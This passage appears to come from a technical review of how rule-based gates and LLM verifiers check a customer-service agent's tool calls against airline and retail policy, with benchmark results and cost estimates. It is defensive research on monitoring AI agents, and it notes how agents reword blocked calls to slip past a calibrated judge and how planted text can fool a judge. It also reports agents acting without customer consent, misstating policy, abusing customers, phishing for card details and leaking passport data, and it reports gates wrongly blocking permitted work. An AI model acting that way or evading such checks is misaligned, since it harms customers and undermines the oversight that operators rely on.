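Because the agent reacts to blocks, a gate can do better if it takes earlier blocks into account. Ray illustrates this with a small invented model in which the agent may try once more after a refusal. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it didn't, but the judge gives it the same score in either case. With the risk limited to 5% per episode, the best gate that uses information about the first proposal blocks 0.55 compliant calls on average.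 A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

The formal guarantee holds however the agent reacts when the gate refuses a call, because it covers every possible sequence of proposals. Refusals can still reduce task success, as they did in tests by Sankar and colleagues when the agent received no explanation. A calibrated judge's certified miss rate can stop applying when the agent rewords a blocked call, because the new version may no longer resemble the violations in the calibration set.

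## Which rules each kind of check can cover

A formal guarantee applies only to the clauses that someone has turned into rules, and some clauses are hard to convert. The difficulty usually depends mainly on the information a clause refers to, since a number in a database is easier to check than a remark in a conversation.

### Five kinds of clause

The airline policy of τ²-bench contains clauses of five kinds:

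| Kind | Clause from the airline policy | What can decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Fields and amounts | A booking may have at most five passengers | An exact rule on the call's arguments or the database |
| Order and history | Compensation for a delayed flight comes only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking | An exact rule on the record of earlier calls |
| Consent | The agent must list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" | An exact rule if a trusted program records the consent, otherwise a learned check |
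| Meaning | Travel insurance must cover the customer's reason for cancelling | A learned check or a person |
| Conduct | The agent may not offer compensation unless the customer asks for it | A learned check that reads the agent's replies |

A learned check can attempt all five kinds, but for the first two it risks errors that an exact rule avoids.

An organisation can sometimes turn a clause that needs judgement into one that an exact rule can check by changing how it collects information. If customers choose their reason for cancelling from a menu, the reason becomes a field, and a rule can compare it with the list of insured reasons. The rule still can't check whether the customer chose truthfully. LeanGuard's confirmation screen makes consent checkable in the same way. A few conduct clauses already need no judgement. A program can count tool calls to check that the airline's agent makes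 no more than one per turn, and it can compare the agent's message word for word with the fixed one required when transferring a customer to an employee.

### The airline policy, requirement by requirement

*PolicyGuard* divides the 167-line airline policy into 43 requirements, leaving out sentences that only give information. The researchers labelled each requirement by hand according to what a gate must read to check it:

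| What the gate must read | Requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the call's arguments | 14 | 32.6% |
| The result of an earlier lookup | 10 | 23.3% |
| The dialogue | 15 | 34.9% |
| Both a lookup and the dialogue | 4 | 9.3% |

They conclude that a gate that reads only a tool call's arguments cannot check 29 of the 43 requirements (67.4%). This limit applies to gates that work as they describe ToolGuard's, not to formal checks in general. NOMOS reads tool results and LeanGuard reads the database, so gates like these could also check the ten requirements that depend on a lookup, bringing the total to 24 of 43 (55.8%). They could also check parts of the four mixed requirements. For example, stored data is enough to check every ground for cancelling except a reason covered by insurance, which depends on what the customer said.

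Of the 15 requirements that depend only on the dialogue, six make the agent ask for something, such as the customer's user ID. Five concern the agent's conduct, two depend on what the customer approved or requested, and two set compensation for particular complaints.

Some labels are debatable. One of the 14 "arguments only" requirements is that a flight change must keep the same origin and destination. To check whether the origin has changed, a gate needs the current booking as well as the new flights. The researchers themselves identified three borderline requirements, and counting those as "arguments only" would reduce the 67.4% to 60.5%.

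A more capable model or solver can't make up for a missing input, and *PolicyGuard* derives what the missing input costs. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies given both. A predictor that sees only A estimates this probability, and its error is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the call complies, 0 if not). The smallest error it can achieve is

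E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)].

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not seeing the history. Suppose an agent makes many identical booking calls and the customer has confirmed 80% of them. The history shows whether each call was confirmed, so the first term is zero. The second is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whatever method the predictor uses. Without the history, a gate has to block every such call to avoid letting an unconfirmed one through, much as the verifier without the dialogue did.

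### How much the formal systems encode

The formal systems encode different amounts of the same airline policy:

| System | Airline rules | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, by Yu and colleagues | 10 compiled rules | No candidate rules from 2 of the 8 sections |
| LeanGuard, by Sankar and colleagues | 14 rules: a permit, a format check and 12 requirements | Clauses that a gate on tool calls can't enforce |
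| Soteria | 24 rules | The customer's confirmation |
| The solver-based gate of Winston and colleagues | An SMT-LIB file; a language model judged an early draft to cover about 95% of the policy | Many rules in the draft were too loose |

Dividing these counts by 43 doesn't give a coverage share, because one rule may combine several requirements. The counts also don't show how faithful each rule is.

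Yu and colleagues tested what a rule set can leave out. They took 100 write calls that had passed their hand-written reference rules (16 for airline and 9 for retail) and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full policy. The model flagged 14 as violating clauses that the rules did not contain. In one, the agent had changed a booking's origin or destination, and in another it had not recalculated a price. The model makes mistakes, so 14% is only a rough estimate of how much the rules miss. But origins and prices are stored data, so exact rules could have covered these clauses. Much of what formal systems leave out is therefore policy that logic could express but nobody has translated into rules yet.

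The share of clauses encoded also doesn't reliably indicate the share of violations prevented. The confirmation requirement is one of 43 requirements, but it accounted for 61% of NOMOS's 226 refusals on the airline tasks and 84% of its 208 refusals in retail. These shares are partly due to a strict reading of the requirement, under which each change needs its own "yes". Even so, an airline that encoded every requirement except this one would cover 98% of them and still lack the rule that its agent breaks most often.

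LeanGuard's refusals are more varied. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped on τ²-bench, 338 lacked the customer's confirmation and 268 involved a booking, order or account that didn't belong to the customer. Another 551 were invalid calls, nearly all from telecom agents that tried to use tools on the customer's phone. A gate can block those calls by checking a list of permitted tools, without interpreting the policy.

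### Harm that a gate on tool calls can't see

LeanGuard has two kinds of gap in its coverage, with opposite consequences. The first is tools whose effects it can't determine. LeanGuard blocks calls to these tools, so the gap makes the agent less useful but does not let attacks through. In the DTap attack tests, excluding the medical domain, such calls made up 3,187 of the 24,461 that LeanGuard stopped (13%). Engineers can close part of the gap by writing the missing descriptions of tools' effects. A tool for trading options, for instance, had no reviewed description. But a general shell command can do almost anything, so it needs another method, such as Tether's trial run in a disposable layer.

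The second gap is harm in the agent's replies, which no rule on tool calls can block. Sankar and colleagues separately counted the customer-service and travel attacks that DTap judges only on the reply text. These attacks succeeded in 41.0% of episodes without a gate and 30.2% with LeanGuard. The decrease is hard to interpret because each figure excludes episodes that received no verdict, and the excluded episodes differ between the two.

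Across all tested domains, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard. It allowed no state-changing call in any of these episodes, and no call at all in 158 of them. For example, agents misstated company policy, abused customers or asked for card details under a false pretext. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard cut the success rate to zero for three types of direct attack that need a tool call, such as ordering excessive tests. The other five types, which include manipulating a diagnosis, still succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of cases.

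An airline's agent could similarly promise a refund that the policy forbids, without calling any tool. To prevent this, a check has to run on each reply before it reaches the customer. *PolicyGuard* suggests running its verifier on every turn where necessary, instead of only on write calls, but this would require many more model calls.

### What learned checks do with the clauses they accept

A learned check can receive all 43 requirements as text, so in principle it can cover them all. But its accuracy can differ between clauses, and the few available measurements show errors on clauses that look easy.

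Yu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 airline and retail write calls using only the clauses that their hand-written rules encode. The model's verdicts differed from the rules' results on 77 calls. The researchers checked these against the recorded tool results and found the model wrong about the facts in 30. Four times, it judged a booking made 23 hours earlier to be outside the 24-hour window. Seven times, it flagged a cabin change because nobody had verified that the flights were unflown, although all of them were still in the future. It also approved six calls with wrongly calculated baggage charges. The rules were wrong in three cases, and one case remained unresolved.

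The other 43 disagreements were about how to read the confirmation clause. In 24, the two checks differed on whether one "yes" covers several announced changes. In 19, they differed on whether the agent had properly listed the details first, which the hand-written rules don't check. The sample was chosen to include many violations, so 30 errors in 159 calls is not a general error rate. Still, a program can check a 24-hour limit with one comparison, so there is little reason to use a language model for that clause.

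Learned checks can also miss calls made out of order. *PolicyGuard* reports the share of executed write calls that skipped a required lookup, on tasks where the agent should make a change. With the verifier, this share fell from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4, from 18.5% to 15.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 14.7% to 4.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The verifier had the record of earlier calls, and an exact rule on the same record would block every such call, provided someone had encoded the required lookup.

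A learned check may also enforce clauses that aren't in the policy. Of the 182 calls that LeanGuard allowed on τ²-bench but a language model flagged, 69 concerned behaviour for which LeanGuard had no rule, including 23 transfers to a human employee, where LeanGuard's rules may have real gaps. But another 23 concerned the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, which the benchmark's policy doesn't regulate. A further 37 flags concerned facts that weren't available to the model, such as a record that the customer was abroad when the agent switched on roaming.

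Most of these measurements concern clauses where the right answer can be checked against records. To measure accuracy on clauses about meaning and conduct, people would first have to label the cases, and they might disagree about what counts as a "subjective recommendation".

### A judge inside a formal rule

Both kinds of check can apply to a single policy clause. An exact rule checks the parts that depend on data, and a learned judge assesses only the question about meaning. In Ray's formal model, a rule's condition may combine exact tests with semantic predicates, which are true-or-false statements about meaning. A judge with known error rates estimates whether each predicate is true.

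One of his examples is a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients:

block ⇔ contains_personal_data(body) ∧ ¬approved(recipient).

The gate looks up the recipient in a list, and the judge reads the body:

| Recipient | Judge finds personal data | Judge finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Allow | Allow |
| Not approved | Block | Allow |

The judge's answer affects the verdict only when the recipient is unapproved. If the list of approved recipients is correct, the verdict can therefore be wrong only when the recipient is unapproved and the judge is mistaken about the body.

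In an invented example, an agent writes 1,000 emails, 900 of them to approved recipients. Of the other 100, 20 contain personal data. The judge misses 10% of the emails with personal data and wrongly flags 4% of those without. The combined check then misses 2 of the 20 violations and wrongly blocks about 3 of the 80 harmless emails to unapproved recipients. If a learned check decided the whole clause with the same error rates, it would also miss 2 violations, but it would wrongly block about 39 of the 980 compliant emails. The combination reduces false blocks but not misses, because the judge still has to detect every violation. An organisation should therefore measure the judge's errors on emails to unapproved recipients, since only those errors affect the combined check's decisions.

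The airline's cancellation clause can take the same form:

allow ⇔ unflown ∧ (hours ≤ 24 ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ business ∨ (insured ∧ reason_covered)).

Only `reason_covered` needs a judge. If the customer with the 31-hour-old booking has an economy ticket, no insurance and a flight that is still operating, the exact conditions already forbid the cancellation. If the customer is insured and hasn't flown, the verdict depends on the judge. A mistaken "yes" would then allow a forbidden cancellation, whereas in the email rule a mistaken "no" is the dangerous error. The judge's threshold therefore has to suit the predicate's role in each rule.

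A gate can check whether it needs the judge by evaluating the rule twice, once with the semantic predicate true and once with it false. If both results are the same, the exact facts determine the outcome and the judge isn't needed. A solver can do this by leaving the predicate unspecified and running the consistency and entailment tests. Calling the judge only when needed reduces model calls and limits what an attacker can achieve. Text planted in an email might cause the judge to wrongly report that the body contains no personal data, but it can't add a recipient to the approved list.

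Existing systems fill in semantic predicates differently. According to *PolicyGuard*, FORGE's published airline policy searches messages for words on hand-made lists. This is exact but fails when a customer uses different words. LeanGuard's policy for DTap requires an independent review of the exact text or order before an agent publishes content or places an order. The formal rule checks that the review exists, but not whether the reviewer was right. The DTap tests issued no reviews, so they don't show how well this works. Ray tests judges on their own rather than inside such rules, so the advantage in the email example is derived from the logic and the assumed error rates, not measured.

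The exact part of a combined rule can also be too permissive. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, Yu and colleagues observed an attack in which Llama-3.3-70B emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. Their policy prohibited sending such details only if the user had not named the address, so the gate allowed the email. Adding a judge of personal data to that rule would not have helped, because the recipient counted as approved. To block the email, the policy would have to specify which data each recipient may receive.

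## Direct comparisons and practical cost

Few studies have run a formal check and a learned check on the same tasks, and most of those compare compiled rules with an LLM verifier. None of the four comparisons below includes a gate that queries an SMT solver on every call, so they can't show whether a live solver does better than a learned check. In three of the four, the researchers tested their own system against others.

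### Compiled guards and an LLM verifier

*PolicyGuard* compares its LLM verifier with ToolGuard, which turns a policy into program code for each tool. ToolGuard's code is public, so the comparison did not require reimplementing it. GPT 5.4 generated both ToolGuard's guards and the verifier's checklists. Before it generated the guards, people sorted the policy's clauses by tool. In the main tests, the verifier used the same model as the agent.

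Each agent attempted the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench four times. The two middle columns count the tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

| Agent | Gate | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Change tasks (of 26) | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 64.0% | 46% |
| | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 57.5% | 52% |
| | Verifier | 24 | 5 | 71.0% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 81.5% | 72% |
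| | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58.5% | 58% |
| | Verifier | 24 | 15 | 84.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 70.0% | 48% |
| | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 51.0% | 44% |
| | Verifier | 24 | 6 | 69.5% | 60% |

ToolGuard helped all three agents refuse forbidden requests, but it also lowered their average task success (pass^1). Sonnet's pass^1 fell most, because Sonnet had been good at the change tasks and ToolGuard blocked many of the changes. With ToolGuard, Sonnet's pass^1 and pass^4 were almost equal, which means nearly every task either always succeeded or always failed. A guard that blocks the correct call every time would produce this pattern.

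Across the three agents, the verifier's advantage over ToolGuard is statistically significant on both refusal tasks and change tasks (p = 0.005 for each). For GPT 5.4 alone, the six-point difference in pass^4 is not significant. With the cheaper GPT 5.4-mini as its verifier, GPT 5.4 had the same pass^4 as with ToolGuard, 52%. When GPT 5.4-mini was also the agent, it made 16 reliable refusals with either ToolGuard or the verifier, and 9 with neither. It reliably completed two change tasks with the verifier, none with ToolGuard and one with neither.

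The verdicts on single calls are consistent with these results. On change tasks, ToolGuard blocked 74% to 79% of proposed write calls, depending on the agent, and the verifier blocked 36% to 55%. Some of these blocks were correct, because an agent can propose a permitted booking before the customer has confirmed it. On refusal tasks, ToolGuard blocked 19 of 34 write calls and the verifier blocked 35 of 37.

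With Sonnet, ToolGuard raised the share of write calls that skipped a required lookup, but probably not the number. On change tasks, the share of executed write calls that skipped one rose from 14.7% without a gate to 35.5% with ToolGuard. But ToolGuard let only 59 write calls through in all the airline tests with Sonnet, compared with 168 without a gate.

The comparison reflects differences in error messages as well as verdicts. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, while the verifier explains what is missing and what the agent should do next. On change tasks, ToolGuard lengthened conversations by about four to six messages and the verifier by about two to four. An agent that gets a fixed error may retry with different arguments without knowing what was wrong, so better messages alone might have recovered some of ToolGuard's losses.

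The results are good evidence that automatically generated guards without access to the dialogue can seriously harm a capable agent, but much weaker evidence about how a reviewed rule set would perform with a record of what the customer confirmed.

### NOMOS and a reimplemented verifier

Yu and colleagues reimplemented a PolicyGuard-style verifier and compared it with NOMOS's ten compiled airline rules. They used the same 50 tasks, with five attempts per task, and a much smaller agent model with 26 billion parameters.

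| | No gate | NOMOS | Reimplemented verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Write calls allowed | 353 | 116 | 174 |
| Write calls refused | – | 226 | 173 |
| Model calls made by the gate | – | 0 | 347 |
| Average time per task | 20.1 s | 21.3 s | 37.1 s |

Neither difference in task success between the two gates is significant. The confidence interval for pass^5 runs from 6 points in favour of NOMOS to 18 points in favour of the verifier, so the results don't show that the gates are equally good either.

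The main measured difference was run time. Runs with the verifier took 74% longer on average than runs with NOMOS, and their 95th-percentile time was 2.8 times as high. The extra time was about 11 seconds per check, including any additional conversation after a refusal.

The verifier allowed 58 more write calls than NOMOS. The comparison covers task success, time and model calls but not violations, so it doesn't show whether the extra write calls complied with the policy. Many of them may be due to the two readings of the confirmation clause.

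When the researchers switched to a local model as the verifier, pass^5 fell to 16.0%, significantly worse than NOMOS and slightly below the result with no gate. An organisation that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider may therefore have to use a much weaker verifier. NOMOS, by contrast, compiled its rules with a local model and needs no model afterwards.

Compiled rules were thus clearly worse in *PolicyGuard*'s comparison and about equal in this one. One likely reason is that NOMOS, unlike ToolGuard, can check confirmations. Another is that overly strict rules do less visible damage to a weak agent than to one like Sonnet, which can complete many change tasks on its own. Nobody has published a test of NOMOS with an agent that capable. Yu and colleagues note that NOMOS and ToolGuard have not been compared in the same test either.

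### LeanGuard and a trained guard

Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with ToolSafe, whose guard model, TS-Guard, was trained with reinforcement learning to judge single tool calls. They ran TS-Guard on the same 278 tasks with the same five agents as LeanGuard.

In 28 of 1,390 runs without a gate, agents executed a call that the Lean policy forbids. This happened in 22 runs with ToolSafe, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), and in none with LeanGuard. Task success was 72.7% without a gate, 71.6% with ToolSafe and 70.9% with LeanGuard and feedback.

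LeanGuard was certain to score zero because the researchers used its own rules to count violations. ToolSafe also had a different purpose. According to *PolicyGuard*, ToolSafe's feedback depends on a safety score rather than reasoning about a policy. The test therefore confirms that a general safety model is a poor substitute for a policy check, as the results for harmful-text classifiers suggested. It provides little evidence about a verifier or classifier that receives the airline's rules.

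### Two counts of LeanGuard's violations

Sankar and colleagues also measured violations with an LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and got a very different result. The judge checked executed calls against the benchmark's written policy, which includes clauses missing from the Lean policy.

| | Runs with a call that the Lean rules forbid | Runs that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 28 of 1,390 (2.0%) | 131 of 1,346 (9.7%) |
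| LeanGuard, refusal only | 0 | 75 of 1,346 (5.6%) |
| LeanGuard with feedback | 0 | 88 of 1,349 (6.5%) |

LeanGuard eliminated violations of its own rules, but the violation rate measured by the judge fell by only a third when LeanGuard gave feedback, from 9.7% to 6.5% (p = 0.002). For the agent with 9 billion parameters, the rate measured by the judge stayed at 5.1%.

The exact count for the runs without a gate is too low because it does not include missing confirmations. The judge's count is also flawed, because the judge was one of the five agents and so graded some of its own runs, and because it did not have access to all the records that LeanGuard used.

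The researchers audited the 88 flagged runs with feedback and found errors by both the judge and LeanGuard. The judge had flagged 97 calls in these runs, out of the 182 flags discussed earlier. At least 36 of the 97 look like mistakes by the judge: 22 depended on trusted facts that it did not see, and 14 concerned the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests. Another 18 concerned transfers to an employee or consent that the Lean policy didn't require, and these may point to real gaps in the formal policy. Most of the rest (38) concerned consent for which LeanGuard had a confirmation on record, but some of these confirmations were faulty. The audit also found requirements that the Lean policy omits, such as a limit on the total amount of mobile data an agent may add. Neither the judge's count nor LeanGuard's reliably measures compliance with the written policy.

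Yu and colleagues got a similar result when they asked a frontier model about 109 calls from successful runs that NOMOS's compiled rules would have refused. The model considered 57 of them permitted. In 48 of these, the disagreement was about whether one "yes" covers several announced changes. Six more were refusals to act before the customer had been authenticated, and the records supported the rules. The last three were false blocks from the faulty basic economy rule described earlier.

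A company comparing two gates should first agree on how to interpret the disputed clauses and have people label a sample of calls as compliant or not. Scoring with formal rules instead will favor a formal gate, and scoring with a language model may favor a verifier built on a similar model.

### Rules and verifiers under pressure from users

*TACT-Bench* tests agents with users who try to persuade them to break a policy. Its researchers propose a benchmark rather than a gate, so they have less of a stake in which defence performs best.

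The setting is a simulated shop with 33 tools. The researchers wrote 40 tasks by hand, 17 with a manipulative user and 23 harmless ones, and expanded them automatically to 2,852. The policy explicitly forbids what each manipulative user wants. The user never sees the policy, but adapts to the agent's replies and persists after a refusal. In many tasks, the user eventually gives up and asks for something the policy permits.

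The benchmark counts a conversation with a manipulative user as a failure if

(the agent called a forbidden tool) ∨ (the final database state is wrong).

The second condition matters when comparing gates. Suppose a customer can't get a refund to a new gift card and then accepts a refund to an existing card. A gate that blocks both refunds has prevented the violation, but the conversation still counts as a failure. The benchmark also has a combined score that gives credit for a safe refusal in proportion to the agent's success on matching harmless tasks, so an agent that refuses everything gets no credit.

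The two kinds of defence tested, compiled rules and an LLM verifier, reduced the failure rate by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average and did not consistently improve the combined score. The failure rate also counts permitted actions left unfinished, so the small reduction doesn't mean that the defences let most forbidden actions through. The checklist verifier often refused harmless work, and conversations ended correctly far less often after it blocked an action than after the rules did.

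The result is a reason to be cautious about the other comparisons, because their simulated customers are mostly honest. But it comes from a single retail policy, so it doesn't show which kind of defence would do better at an airline or a bank.

### What each decision costs

The published figures on speed and model calls cover very different designs:

| Check | Time per decision | Model calls per write call |
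|---|---|---|
| Live solver (Winston and colleagues) | No published time for Z3 | 1, to fill in the facts |
| NOMOS | 3 µs on average | 0 |
| LeanGuard | No published time | 0 with a real confirmation screen |
| LLM verifier (*PolicyGuard*) | 2.6 to 19.2 s (medians for four set-ups) | 1 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 23 ms for each rule | 1 for each rule it checks |

Winston and colleagues do not report how long Z3 takes per call. Z3 probably takes little time compared with the model call before it, since most values are fixed by then, but that is a guess. Using a solver doesn't necessarily save money on models, because in their design GPT-4o has to read the conversation for every checked call, much as a verifier does, and again if the agent retries. GPT-4o doesn't have to reason about the policy, so its answers can be shorter than a verifier's.

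The closest published figure to LeanGuard's decision time is the 2 ms median for its search for a permitted correction. That search can try up to 32 versions of a call, so a single decision presumably takes milliseconds at most. NOMOS's 3 µs is an average over 1,801 replayed calls and covers only the decision.

ToolGuard makes no model calls either, but its guards look up facts in the company's database. *PolicyGuard* estimates from the guards' source code, not from measurement, that these lookups add 7 to 10 read calls per change task.

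A check that decides quickly can still lead to a high total cost, because the agent continues the conversation after a refusal. In the airline tests, 200 conversations with Sonnet cost $47.07 without a gate, $50.26 with the verifier and $58.76 with ToolGuard. ToolGuard also cost more than the verifier with Gemini ($21.45 versus $19.86), but less with GPT 5.4 ($11.67 versus $13.08).

The total cost depends on the number of checks as well as the price of each one. The *PolicyGuard* verifier ran between 1.1 and 1.6 times per task, depending on the set-up, because it checks only write calls. In the LeanGuard tests, ToolSafe checked 11,997 calls in 1,390 runs, or almost nine per run. A company that uses a language model to check every tool call could therefore pay for several times as many checks as one that checks only write calls.

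### Writing and maintaining the rules

Formal checks shift much of the work to people. None of the figures below are in working hours. Nobody has measured maintenance, so the last two columns are based on the designs.

| Check | Preparation | When the policy changes | When a tool changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live solver (Winston and colleagues) | About 600 lines from Amazon's tool, then manual tuning; a list of variables for each tool | Edit the formulas and test for loose rules | Update the tool's variables |
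| NOMOS | 34 conditions with code for three domains, and two tables | Recompile; change the code of a condition if its meaning changes | Update the tables and recompile |
| LeanGuard | 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean for 43 tools, and an adapter | Edit the rules and rebuild the proofs | Update the adapter and the affected rules |
| LLM verifier (*PolicyGuard*) | A generated checklist for each write tool | Replace the policy text and regenerate the checklists | Generate a new checklist |
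| PolicyGuard-4B | 59,997 labelled examples | Supply the new rule as input | Test on the new calls; retrain if accuracy falls |

Suppose the invented airline extends its cancellation limit from 24 to 48 hours. An engineer changes a number in the solver's file or a Lean policy. With NOMOS, the limit is in the code of a condition, so recompiling the policy would not be enough. With a verifier, someone replaces the sentence in the policy and regenerates the checklist. If they forget to regenerate the checklist, the verifier receives two different limits and has to follow its instruction to prioritize the policy.

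The number of rules is a poor guide to the work involved. LeanGuard's retail policy has 17 rules in 97 lines, while its airline policy has 14 rules in 288 lines. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues used a single template of eight rules but also needed reviewed descriptions of 199 tools. An organisation whose tools change often would have to keep such descriptions up to date.

Automatic compilation can save some of this work without an obvious loss of quality. Yu and colleagues compared three sets of airline rules in the same gate. Their locally compiled set, which took 40 model calls, had a pass^1 of 47.6%, compared with 42.8% for a hand-written set of 16 rules and 46.4% for rules from a frontier model. Only the difference between the compiled and hand-written sets is significant, and only for pass^1, but all three sets use conditions that people had programmed first.

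Learned checks need maintenance that formal ones largely avoid. When a provider withdraws a model or a company switches to a cheaper one, the company has to retest the verifier, even if its policy and tools are unchanged. A live solver that gets its facts from a language model also needs this retesting.

### An estimate for 100,000 write calls a day

The airline tests in *PolicyGuard* provide enough data for a rough estimate of what a verifier costs at scale. It rests on these assumptions:

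- Agents propose 100,000 write calls a day, including those that the gate then refuses, and the verifier checks each one once.
- Policies and conversations are about as long as in the airline tests.
- Prices are those the researchers paid, without discounts for reused text.
- The cost of a check is the increase in total spending divided by the number of checks, so it includes the extra conversation after a refusal.

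With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, 200 conversations cost $13.08 instead of $10.83. The increase is $0.01125 per conversation. At 1.27 checks per conversation, one check costs $0.01125 / 1.27, or about 0.89 cents. The same calculation for the other set-ups gives:

| Verifier | Cost per check | Cost per day | Median delay per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.89 cents | $890 | 7.9 s |
| GPT 5.4-mini | about 0.25 cents | about $250 | 2.6 s |
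| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.23 cents | $1,230 | 11.3 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 cents | $440 | 19.2 s |

The figure for GPT 5.4-mini is the least certain, because it depends on a reported saving of "about 13%". Newer models have different prices, so a company should repeat the calculation with the prices it pays. A single verifier call costs the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price.

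At $890 a day, the GPT 5.4 verifier would cost about $325,000 a year. NOMOS would need about 0.3 seconds of computing time a day for the same 100,000 decisions at 3 µs each, so nearly all of its cost would come from writing, reviewing and updating rules. But a company with 1,000 write calls a day would pay only about $3,250 a year for the verifier, which is probably less than it would pay an engineer to formalise the policy.

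The checks also delay customers. The GPT 5.4 verifier would spend 790,000 seconds a day on checks, so about nine would be running at any moment on average, which computers can easily handle. But in the tests, the average task took 45.3 seconds with the verifier and 32.4 seconds without it. GPT 5.4-mini almost eliminated the delay, averaging 32.8 seconds per task, but it improved pass^4 only half as much.

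Wrong decisions could easily cost more than the checks. Suppose 95,000 of the 100,000 calls comply with the policy, and each false block costs $5 of an employee's time. Then each additional percentage point in the false-block rate costs $4,750 a day, more than five times the bill for the GPT 5.4 verifier. A missed violation may cost anything from a small refund to a fine. At these costs, the airline should choose the gate that makes fewer expensive mistakes on its own policy, even if it costs more to run.
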